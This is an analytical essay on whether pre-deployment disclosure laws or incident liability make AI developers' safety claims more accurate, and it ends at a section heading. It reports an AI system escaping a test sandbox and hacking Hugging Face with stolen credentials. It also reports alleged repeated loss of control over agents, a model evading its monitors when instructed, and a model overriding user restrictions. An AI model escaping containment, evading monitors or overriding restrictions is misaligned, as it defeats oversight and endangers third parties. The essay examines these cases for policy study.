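# Pre-Deployment Disclosure Duties and Incident Liability: Which Makes AI Developers' Safety Claims Less Optimistic?

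## Optimistic safety claims and the two rules meant to curb them

Companies that build advanced AI models publish statements about how dangerous the models are and how well the companies control the danger. They write most of these statements themselves, before anyone outside can check them, about products they want to release. Governments have two broad ways to encourage accuracy. They can require a developer to publish or submit its risk assessment before it deploys a model, or they can make the developer pay if the model later causes harm. California took the first approach in a 2025 law, SB 53. The lawsuits that American states and private plaintiffs have brought against OpenAI rely partly on the second.

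The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the general-purpose models that require the most computation. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training, with stricter duties for companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that the labs reveal so little about their testing and governance that outsiders find it hard, and sometimes impossible, to check the labs' own safety claims.

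### From test to lawsuit: GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, 2026, is the safety document for a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. It describes many tests of whether Sol, the strongest of the three, could break into computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, set Sol a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol finished it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol also solved 19 of 197 problems set by Irregular, a security lab, that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. In OpenAI's own most open-ended test, Sol searched for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time. It found credible memory errors and turned some into partial exploits, but it never produced a complete working attack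 on its own.

OpenAI used these results to claim, near the top of the document, that in testing the models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets, and that they do not reach "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework.

Twelve days later, on July 21, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the system got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the attack a "warning shot". The company promised stronger safeguards, and California sued it on November 16.

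The attack does not refute the July claim, at least on the public evidence. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI has described the models involved as a combination of GPT-5.6 and a more capable model it had not released, so nobody outside can tell how much GPT-5.6 did. Whether Hugging Face's servers count as a hardened target is also debatable.

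The state's own case concerns different statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from the models under test and, in the preceding weeks, missed or ignored signs that agents had already got out. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified.

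Even a dramatic incident can be relevant to only some of a developer's safety claims. Often there will be no incident, so no event will give anyone a reason to re-examine the document containing those claims.

### Four kinds of statement

OpenAI's sentence about hardened targets is a *safety claim*, meaning a developer's statement about how dangerous its model is or how well the developer controls that danger. The term also covers assurances made outside formal documents, such as the ones about strict control that California disputes.

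When developers release a model, they describe its tests and risks in a *model report*, often called a system card, such as the GPT-5.6 card. These reports sometimes include unfavorable findings. When OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, it claimed that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more inclined to stay within its instructions and authority. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful to the systems that monitor it. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes could.

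A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Kierans and colleagues trace the tool to nuclear energy and other safety-critical industries. The GPT-5.6 card contains something like a small safety case. OpenAI argued that Sol fell short of Critical because it produced no working critical-severity exploit in the tested software. It then argued that Terra and Luna also fall short because they are smaller and score lower than Sol on stand-in tests such as capture-the-flag puzzles. A critic could challenge each step, for instance by asking whether puzzle scores track the ability to build real exploits. A full safety case would have to address that question and also cover the safeguards and the intended use.

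Last, a *risk forecast* is a stated probability, rate or date for a future harm or dangerous capability. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break its harassment policy. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded the new replies automatically. There is plenty of data on everyday misbehaviour like this. A forecast that a model will help somebody build a weapon would have the same form but far less data behind it.

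### Five ways for a claim to be optimistic

A safety claim is optimistic if it puts the risk lower, or the certainty higher, than the developer's evidence supports, regardless of whether harm later occurs. If the evidence supports a one percent risk, a developer that reports zero is being optimistic even if nothing ever goes wrong. Had it reported one percent, the claim would not be optimistic even if the harm then happened.

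The plainest form of optimistic safety claim is a deliberate misstatement, in which the developer knows its evidence points to more danger than it reports. Florida's Attorney General makes a similar accusation in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Proving this would take evidence of what people inside the company knew.

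A developer is honestly overconfident when it believes its claim but the evidence is too thin for the certainty it expresses. This error is easy to make with capability tests, because a model that fails a test may succeed with better prompting or more time. OpenAI acknowledged this when it called its evaluations a lower bound on what the models might do. But its conclusion that the models "do not reach" Critical omits that qualification, so a reader who sees only the conclusion will be more confident than the tests warrant. Developers also make plain mistakes. In September OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Such a mistake can make a model look better or worse, and nothing about it suggests intent.

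Selective testing can make safety claims too optimistic even when every reported number is true, because the developer decides which tests to run, under what settings, and for how long. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks in one hacking benchmark for GPT-5.6 and attributed the omission to infrastructure problems. For the versions it released in August, it ran all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, most usage happens there. OpenAI disclosed both choices and both have innocent explanations, but they show how much discretion a developer has. A model that behaves well when it reasons briefly may behave differently when it reasons for an hour. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a harsher claim. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for an older model, GPT-4o, into one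 week, which would have left the company with fewer problems to report.

Safety claims can also be vague. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of severe harm. It also forecast that replies with prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% with Sol, but said the model still met its "safety bar", without saying there what rate would have failed. The two percentages could turn out wrong, but it is hard to imagine an observation that would prove "sufficiently" wrong, so a developer can use such a word at any level of risk.

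Silence is the hardest form to notice because the reader has to know what is missing. Regular readers of model reports can compare one company's with another's. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi remarked that OpenAI's card lacked the kind of alignment examination he would expect for a model from its rival Anthropic, though he credited OpenAI with pointing out Sol's tendency to override user restrictions. The California Attorney General complains of a larger omission, saying that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details of the full set of incidents.

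The five forms can overlap (a company that avoids a test because it fears the result is being both selective and silent), but separating them is useful because the same rule affects them differently. If a law only fines developers for false numbers, a developer can avoid the fine by replacing "fewer than 10 in 100,000" with "low", which is vague instead of false. A duty to publish every test result stops developers from staying silent about results, but it also gives them a reason not to run the test. Having to pay damages after an incident may make a developer more careful about what it promises, but it may also make its lawyers nervous about candid memos that a plaintiff could later use in court.

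### The two rules and their neighbours

A *disclosure duty* is a legal duty to publish or submit safety claims before or at deployment, under which the developer doesn't need permission to deploy. SB 53 imposes such a duty because it requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model and then allows the developer to deploy it.

Disclosure differs from licensing, under which a regulator can refuse to allow a release. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have prohibited deploying models that failed defined safety tests. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* compares the two bills and finds SB 53 weaker because it requires companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works. That is a fair criticism of SB 53 as a means of preventing accidents, but it doesn't settle whether the law makes companies' descriptions more accurate.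 GPT-5.6 went through something closer to licensing for a while. OpenAI first offered it in a limited preview under a government access process, but objected to making that process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

*Incident liability* means damages or penalties owed only after a harmful incident. It does not require anyone to write anything beforehand. If an incident occurs, the developer's earlier claims serve as evidence of what it knew or what it led others to believe.

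A *false-statement penalty* is a sanction for a misleading claim, whether or not any incident follows. It is easy to confuse with the other rules because statutes and lawsuits often combine them. Kodama and Chen point out that SB 53, for example, combines its disclosure duty with penalties that also cover false statements. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in the state's suit. Four allege deceptive and unfair trade practices and one alleges fraudulent misrepresentation; these largely concern what the company said. The rest allege negligence, defective products and a public nuisance, and concern what the product did.

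California's suit has the same mixture. According to Engadget, the state seeks $2,500 for each violation of a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a court order ending what it calls a public nuisance. In principle, California could have challenged OpenAI's assurances about its test environments in June, before the attack. It opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, and filed suit in November. The law doesn't require an incident before penalizing a false statement, but an incident makes it much easier to discover that a statement was false.

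### When an optimistic claim pays

Take a developer that is choosing between two versions of a safety claim, one candid and one optimistic, and that cares only about money. Say it expects a value V from releasing the model with the candid version on record, before any damages. It then expects V − q_c·L_c overall, where q_c is the chance of an incident that someone can trace to the model and L_c is what the developer would pay for it. The optimistic version brings in an extra gain B. It also brings the risk of a false-statement penalty, and its own chance and size of payment after an incident, so the developer expects V + B − d·F − q_o·L_o. Subtract the first sum from the second, and the optimistic claim pays when

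B > d·F + (q_o·L_o − q_c·L_c)

In words:

- B is the gain from the optimistic claim: an earlier release, say, or customers whom the candid version would have put off.
- d is the chance that somebody exposes the claim as misleading. The route doesn't matter. It may be an auditor, an employee, a rival's test or an incident.
- F is the false-statement penalty that follows exposure.
- q_o and q_c are the chances of an attributable incident with the optimistic or the candid claim on record. They can differ because a reassuring claim may lead users to take fewer precautions, or because a candid report may help a victim trace the harm to its source.
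- L_o and L_c are the payments that would result in each case. They can differ because a court may treat a developer that misled people more harshly than one that warned them, or may treat a written warning as proof that the developer knew.

No payment can exceed A, the developer's reachable assets, which are everything a court could collect, including insurance. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar limit in nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain, while the possible damage has no matching cap. An AI developer's assets limit what it can pay even without such a statute. If it could cause more harm than it could pay for, it is *judgment-proof* with respect to the excess, and liability for that excess does not deter it.

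The part in brackets is a difference, so any liability the developer would owe whichever version it published cancels out. If the published claim changes neither the chance of an incident nor the payment, incident liability has no effect on the choice of claim, however large the damages, though it may still make the developer build a safer model. The difference can even be negative, because candour may make a lawsuit against the developer easier to win. Liability then gives the developer a financial reason to be optimistic.

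In an invented example, the optimistic claim allows an earlier release worth B = $200 million, and the developer has A = $50 billion in reachable assets. Suppose first that the bracket is zero, so only the false-statement penalty deters the claim. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty must reach $2 billion before the claim stops being profitable.

If there is no penalty and an incident would take all the developer's assets, both payments equal A, whichever claim the developer made. The optimistic claim then stops being profitable once it raises the chance of such an incident by 0.4 percentage points ($200 million divided by $50 billion). If both payments were $1 billion instead, the claim would have to raise that chance by 20 percentage points, which a paragraph in a model report is unlikely to do. But when an incident takes everything under either claim, a court can't make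 a misleading developer pay more than a candid one.

The inequality omits damage to reputation, which would act like a larger F, and fear of ruin, which would lead a developer to give a catastrophic payment more weight than its probability alone suggests. Its terms also depend on the form of optimism. A vague phrase or an omission may bring in most of B while leaving almost nothing that anyone could expose as false, so d·F is close to zero from the start.

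A more basic limit is that the inequality describes calculated optimism, not honest error. A developer that sincerely believes an overconfident claim never makes this calculation, because it thinks the claim is candid and sees nothing to expose. A heavier penalty might persuade it to recheck its figures, which might well catch a misconfigured test. The penalty would do much less to correct a developer that is still overconfident after checking.

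## How a duty to disclose before deployment changes what developers say

A developer that is sincerely overconfident has little reason to revise its view until something makes its staff go back over the evidence. A disclosure duty might do that, because a company that must publish a risk assessment has to carry one out, or at least write one up. The duty might also make a calculating developer more candid, if readers hold gaps in its report against it. Both effects depend on what the law requires the developer to write, and existing laws require less than one might expect.

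### What developers must report, when and to whom

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish two documents. One is a framework, a standing policy on how the company handles catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

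The other document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of it is routine, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law, so companies that already publish such cards can continue to do so.

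New York and Illinois copied most of these provisions. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, notes that New York's original act had no counterpart to the transparency report and that an amendment added one. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Kodama and Chen. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

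Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign it report mainly to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The public may get only summaries, which signatories publish "as necessary" (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*).

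| Rules | Standing framework | Report on each model | Risk forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public, with a yearly review | Public, before or at deployment | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public and "in detail" | Public, before or at deployment | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Public, from January 2028 | Public, before or at deployment, with machine-readable summaries | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Unredacted, to the AI Office | To the AI Office, before the model goes on the market | Expected date of reaching the next risk tier |

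None of the three state laws requires a risk forecast. A large developer could probably comply by writing that it assessed the model under its framework, that the model stayed below its threshold, and that no outside evaluator took part. Such a disclosure would describe the developer's judgment without giving a probability that the judgment is wrong. OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy went beyond what these laws require, since harassment falls far outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

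The European forecast is about capabilities. A signatory divides each major risk into tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Samwald and colleagues allow it to give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and to draw on surveys or on estimates made jointly with other developers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A company might write that it expects to enter its next cyber tier between March and December 2027, most likely by August. An optimistic forecast would give a later date than the company's own evidence suggests.

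Outsiders may never see that date, because it is in the framework sent to the AI Office. Under the Code, the Office will also treat information about future developments as subject to change. This is reasonable because plans change, but it also makes it easy for a developer to explain away a date that was too late from the start.

The Code also comes closest to requiring a safety case. Before a model goes on the market, a signatory must analyze and estimate each risk, decide whether it is acceptable by criteria set in advance, and report on the process. The states require developers to summarize their assessments, but not to argue that the model is safe enough. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged the minimum standard in the Code's safety chapter to be one that "goes far beyond current industry practices". A company can decline to sign, as Meta did, but Kodama and Chen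 explain that it must then show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

Timing limits what a reader can do with a report. Under the state laws, the report can appear on release day, when customers are already signing up and no outsider has had time to check it. A European signatory must finalize its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give the AI Office access within five business days. That leaves the Office about a week, which is enough time to ask questions but far too little to repeat the tests.

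The state reports also omit models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. OpenAI had not released at least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, so the public transparency report on GPT-5.6 did not have to cover that model.

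### Why silence might give bad news away

In theory, a company with a good product will disclose its quality without a legal duty to do so. Sanford Grossman developed this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Economists now call it unravelling, because silent sellers begin to disclose one after another.

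Suppose five developers have models with a 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent chance of causing a serious incident. Each developer knows its own figure. Customers know the five figures but not which developer has which, and they pay less for models they believe are riskier. A developer can prove its figure or stay silent, but it can't prove a false one.

If all five developers stay silent, customers assume each model carries the average risk of 3 percent. The developers at 1 and 2 percent lose business, so they publish. The undisclosed risks now average 4 percent, so the developer at 3 percent publishes too. The remaining two average 4.5 percent, so the developer at 4 percent publishes. Customers can now work out that the last model carries a 5 percent risk, so its developer gains nothing by hiding it.

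The reasoning doesn't depend on these numbers. A developer with risk r publishes whenever r is lower than the average risk of the developers that stay silent. In any silent group whose members differ in risk, the safest is below the average, so it always has a reason to publish. If this worked for AI, a disclosure duty would add almost nothing, because readers could assume the worst about every missing test and developers would supply those tests to avoid that inference.

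It depends on four conditions, though. Readers must be able to verify what a developer publishes, and the published words must have a fixed meaning. Readers must also know that the developer has a result to show, and think worse of the developer if it shows nothing. Each condition is doubtful for frontier models, and a legal duty to publish secures only some of them.

Another laboratory can repeat a benchmark if it gets the same model, tasks and settings. OpenAI's claim that its models could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets is much harder to verify, because it is a claim that something can't happen. An outsider would have to search at least as hard as a determined attacker, and few outsiders have the access or the money.

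Some gaps also have legitimate reasons. SB 53 lets a developer redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A careful company would withhold the details of a pathogen test whether or not the result was alarming. Readers therefore can't treat a redaction as proof of an alarming result, and a company that has one can withhold it without standing out.

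Vague language causes a different problem. In Milgrom's account, a seller may be imprecise as long as it is truthful, and a wary buyer assumes the worst that the statement allows. If a developer says that its risk is between 1 and 5 percent, the buyer assumes 5. But "low" has no agreed upper limit, so the buyer has no worst case to assume. If all five developers in the example write "low", customers learn nothing and still assume the average risk of 3 percent.

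The statutes require a developer to summarize its results but let it define its own thresholds, so two companies can both report that a model stayed below the highest threshold and mean quite different things. Illinois' machine-readable summaries are meant "to facilitate verification of model claims", according to the Illinois General Assembly. They should make it easier to compare companies' reports and spot omissions, but they won't make the claims more precise, because a developer can still write "low" instead of "1 percent".

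In the inequality for when an optimistic claim is worth making, a disclosure duty can reduce B, the gain from optimism, if the required facts stop customers from believing an exaggeration. It can also raise d, the chance of exposure, by putting a specific statement on record that a tester or employee can later contradict. A vague statement does neither, so a duty to publish a summary may only add reassuring statements, while a duty to publish a test score with its settings has a good chance of making claims more accurate.

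### Whether readers notice what is missing

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people assume the worst when someone withholds information. They paired laboratory subjects as senders and receivers. The sender saw a random whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or leave the report blank, but could not show a false number. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the true number was.

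This is the example of the five developers with the scale reversed, so a high number is good news. If everyone reasoned fully, senders would show every number above 1 and receivers would guess 1 when they saw a blank. In practice, senders showed high numbers and often hid low ones. Hiding worked because receivers who saw a blank guessed too high on average. When the experimenters asked senders to predict these guesses, their predictions were accurate on average.

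Receivers became more skeptical when they learned the true number after each of many rounds. Readers of model reports rarely get such feedback. If a developer leaves out a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, years may pass without any event that shows what the test would have found. Even from the Hugging Face attack, readers learned little about most of the claims OpenAI had made that month.

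The experiment may overstate the problem for the most expert readers. Its subjects played a short game for modest sums, whereas rival labs, government testers and persistent bloggers read model reports for a living or nearly so. For instance, the blogger thezvi noticed that OpenAI's card lacked an alignment examination. But most customers don't compare cards from different companies, and if they supply most of the revenue, the opinion of a few experts may not reduce the developer's revenue much.

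A duty that prohibits blanks would solve the problem in this game completely, since the receiver would see every number. To study what senders might do instead, the same three researchers ran the experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (2022), where senders had to report their number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose a complicated report more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in working out the number.

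The writer of a model report can also separate a caveat from the conclusion it qualifies. The GPT-5.6 card puts OpenAI's headline conclusion and its lower-bound caveat in different places, so the reader has to connect them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI arranged the card this way to mislead. Still, a law that regulates what a report contains but not the order lets a developer disclose a fact where few people will read it. None of the three state laws requires the main caveat to appear beside the main conclusion, though such a rule would add very little burden.

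### Developers that would rather not know

The unravelling argument also assumes that everybody knows the developer has run the test. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) and showed that some bad news can then stay hidden, even from readers who reason perfectly.

To see why, take ten developers, two at each risk level from 1 to 5 percent. One developer in each pair has tested its model and knows its figure. The other has not tested and has no idea. Customers can't tell them apart. The tested developers at 1, 2 and 3 percent publish, while those at 4 and 5 percent keep quiet among the five that never tested. Those five have risks that add up to 15, so the average for the seven silent developers is

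(15 + 4 + 5) / 7 ≈ 3.4 percent

Customers who do this calculation correctly still estimate 3.4 percent for the 5 percent model. Neither developer with bad results gains by publishing them, so the unravelling stops.

A duty to disclose test results can leave everyone with less information, because it gives companies less reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) show this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, using a model in which companies choose whether to test. For any given amount of knowledge, consumers are better off if companies have to share it, but companies have more reason to test if they may hide bad results.

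Suppose each of the ten developers loses $100 million in sales for every percentage point of risk that customers think it poses. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that tests will publish a result of 1, 2 or 3 percent and withhold anything higher, in which case customers will assume 3.4 percent. Customers will therefore put the risk of a developer that tests at about 2.6 percent on average. If it doesn't test, they will assume 3.4 percent, so testing is worth about $86 million to it.

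Under a duty to disclose, only untested developers stay silent, so customers put them at 3 percent and don't punish them for hiding bad results. A developer that tests may get a better or worse figure, but the average is also 3 percent, so testing doesn't increase sales on average. A developer that cares only about sales and has to pay for the test therefore won't run it.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude only that voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better than mandatory disclosure, and how much a duty to disclose would discourage AI developers from testing is unknown. Developers would still need to find faults before customers do, and several dangerous abilities are also selling points. For example, a company that wants to sell a model to security teams will measure how well it finds software flaws. A duty to disclose would probably discourage mainly tests with no commercial use, such as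 whether the model can help a novice grow a pathogen or whether it misbehaves when given signs that it is unmonitored. Unfortunately, these are some of the tests that outsiders would most like to see.

The usual reply is that the law can require the tests as well as the results, and the four sets of rules do this to very different degrees. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and then to comply with that description, so it cannot quietly skip an assessment it has promised. But the developer decides what to promise, and because the promise is binding, its lawyers have a reason to prefer "appropriate evaluations" to a list of named tests. The developer can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

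New York's requirement for detail should make such vagueness harder to defend, though much will depend on how the state interprets it. The EU Code goes further because its signatories commit to evaluating their models and completing a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Kodama and Chen add that independent external evaluators should test each new frontier model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The evaluators should have enough computing power and enough access to the model, possibly including a version with minimal safeguards. The recommended minimum time for testing is twenty business days.

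Twenty days of testing a minimally safeguarded model is a serious test, and a developer couldn't easily design it to reveal nothing. Even so, no rule can fully specify how much effort testing requires, and the testers' skill or the number of attempts can change a pass to a fail. OpenAI chose to evaluate its August versions at the lowest reasoning settings, which would have satisfied a rule that required only testing. The rule should also cover the settings, or at least require the developer to report what happens at the highest ones.

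### What happened when heart researchers had to name their outcome first

Medicine offers some evidence on what happens when people can no longer choose their measure after seeing the results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials that tested drugs or dietary supplements between 1970 and 2012. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded the trials.

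Of the 30 trials with results published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers state what they will measure before they have the results, opened in 2000. Before then, a team that measured heart attacks, strokes and deaths could see which result looked best and present it as the main outcome. About half of the later trials still found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, but the researchers could no longer present it as the main outcome.

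The comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, because much else changed in the same decades. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. Earlier researchers may have found the treatments with large effects. Journals also tightened their reporting standards. Because registration coincided with the later period, 55 trials are too few to separate the effects of the two.

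Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two rival explanations. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hadn't changed, and trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to report a benefit than the rest. They concluded only that registration and stricter reporting may have contributed. That seems right, because a fall from 57 to 8 percent is too large to dismiss, but nobody can say how much of it registration caused.

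If registration did cause a good part of the fall, the lesson for AI is encouraging but specific. The heart researchers were mostly not selling anything, so flexibility alone seems to have been enough to tilt their results, and a company with a product to launch has a stronger motive. But the trial rule fixed the question before anyone knew the answer, which the AI laws largely don't do. A transparency report describes the tests after the developer has seen the scores.

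The frameworks are a weak form of registration. A developer must state how it defines its capability thresholds, and OpenAI had a definition of "Critical" on record before it announced that GPT-5.6 fell short of it. This makes it harder for a developer to change a threshold quietly. But the definition leaves open which tests will count, what settings they will use, and what score would change the conclusion. A rule truly equivalent to registration would require the developer to file those choices with a regulator before the final tests, and then report every result against the filing.

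Even this would work less well than in medicine. A heart trial runs once, over several years, and its organizers usually don't know the outcome until the end. AI developers test a model repeatedly while they train it, so they would have a fair idea of the final scores when they filed the plan. An early filing date and letting outside evaluators choose some of the tests would both help.

### AI developers before and after the duties

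Before these laws, American developers disclosed mostly because they had promised to. Beginning in 2023, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary White House commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and graded the companies on what they had made public.

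The average company scored just over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the public could find no evidence that the company had kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company had poor security, since there are sensible reasons for not describing one's defenses to potential thieves. But the zeros count against the unravelling argument, because eleven companies stayed silent on the same commitment. Evidently, the fear of what readers might infer was too weak to make them speak. California's legislature similarly found in SB 53 that not all developers had voluntarily provided reports consistent and sufficient enough to protect the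 public.

The study gives a baseline for how much developers disclosed under voluntary promises, but not for how accurate they were. A company could get the top score for describing its tests and still draw an overly optimistic conclusion from them.

No study appears to have compared model reports from before and after the duties began. In *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published about a year after California's SB 53 passed, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. In their account, it relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check what the companies say. They argue that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. They offer guidance on making the law work and treat its results as still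 to come.

Measuring those results will be difficult. The leading companies published system cards before they had to, so the duty may have changed the content of the cards but not their number. European signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. If a company wrote one framework for both, researchers would struggle to separate the effects of the two sets of rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organization that evaluates AI models, draws on both. Models also became much more capable over the same period, which gave developers more bad news to report. Every company at the frontier falls under at least one of the rules, so researchers have no unregulated group for comparison.

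Comparing topics within the same cards would partly solve this problem. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not matters such as harassment or the quality of medical answers. If developers became more precise about weapons and cyberattacks after January 2026 but not about other topics, the law would be a plausible cause, but so would public worry about those risks.

Researchers would also need to measure accuracy rather than length. They could count how many specific claims in each card an independent tester later contradicted, and whether those claims overstated or understated safety. Length is a poor measure because a long, detailed card can still contain claims that nobody can test. GPT-5.6's card, which appeared about six months after SB 53 took effect, reports many detailed scores but also includes the untestable assurance that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe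 harm.

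## How liability for incidents changes what developers say

Under incident liability, courts award damages for harm, so a developer can write that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk and owe nothing unless someone is harmed. If an incident happens, the developer may have to pay even if every sentence in its model report was accurate. Liability therefore changes safety claims only indirectly. It can lead the developer to change the model that the claims describe, and it gives plaintiffs a reason to examine the claims after an incident.

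The default rule in American law is negligence, under which a company pays if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this rule already covers AI developers, though its details are unsettled. Under strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as storing explosives in populated areas, a company pays even if it took all due care. Courts can add punitive damages to compensation for the victim's loss if the defendant showed reckless indifference to other people's rights.

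### From damages to words

A developer that expects to pay damages may delay the model or repair it. Suppose it sees a 0.5 percent chance of an incident costing $10 billion, and a $30 million repair would cut that chance to 0.1 percent. The repair saves $40 million in expected damages, so the developer makes it. If the model report described serious incidents as very unlikely, the repair brings that claim closer to the truth without changing its wording.

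The effect of liability on what developers say is hard to observe. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over security concerns in the same week that a nonprofit sued it over the Hugging Face attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. But OpenAI also had to consider regulators, customers and its own reputation, so the delay is weak evidence that liability influenced it.

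Liability also affects what a developer is willing to put in writing. In a negligence case, a court may compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Lawyers call this the Hand formula, after the judge who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947. Plaintiffs usually struggle to prove the probability. A developer that has forecast a 0.5 percent chance of a $10 billion harm has given them an estimate, and it looks negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have removed the risk for less than $50 million. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that risk estimates an AI system produces internally could turn the probability from a speculative number into evidence. The developer's own forecasts would be at least as strong evidence. They would also show that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

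An optimistic record is also risky for a developer, because a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a risk that it knew or should have known about. A report that describes the risk as "low" is a poor warning, and the words "should have known" mean that a developer can't always escape liability by skipping an obvious test. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that failure-to-warn claims have drifted toward negligence even under nominally strict product liability law, so the plaintiff must show that the warning was inadequate. Normally the plaintiff must also show that a better warning would have prevented the injury, though courts often presume that people would have heeded it.

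A reassuring report helps the developer's defence until somebody contradicts it. In its answer to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI cited its public safety scorecard as evidence of thorough testing. Whether an optimistic report protects or harms the developer therefore depends a good deal on which internal documents the plaintiff obtains.

### The liability term in numbers

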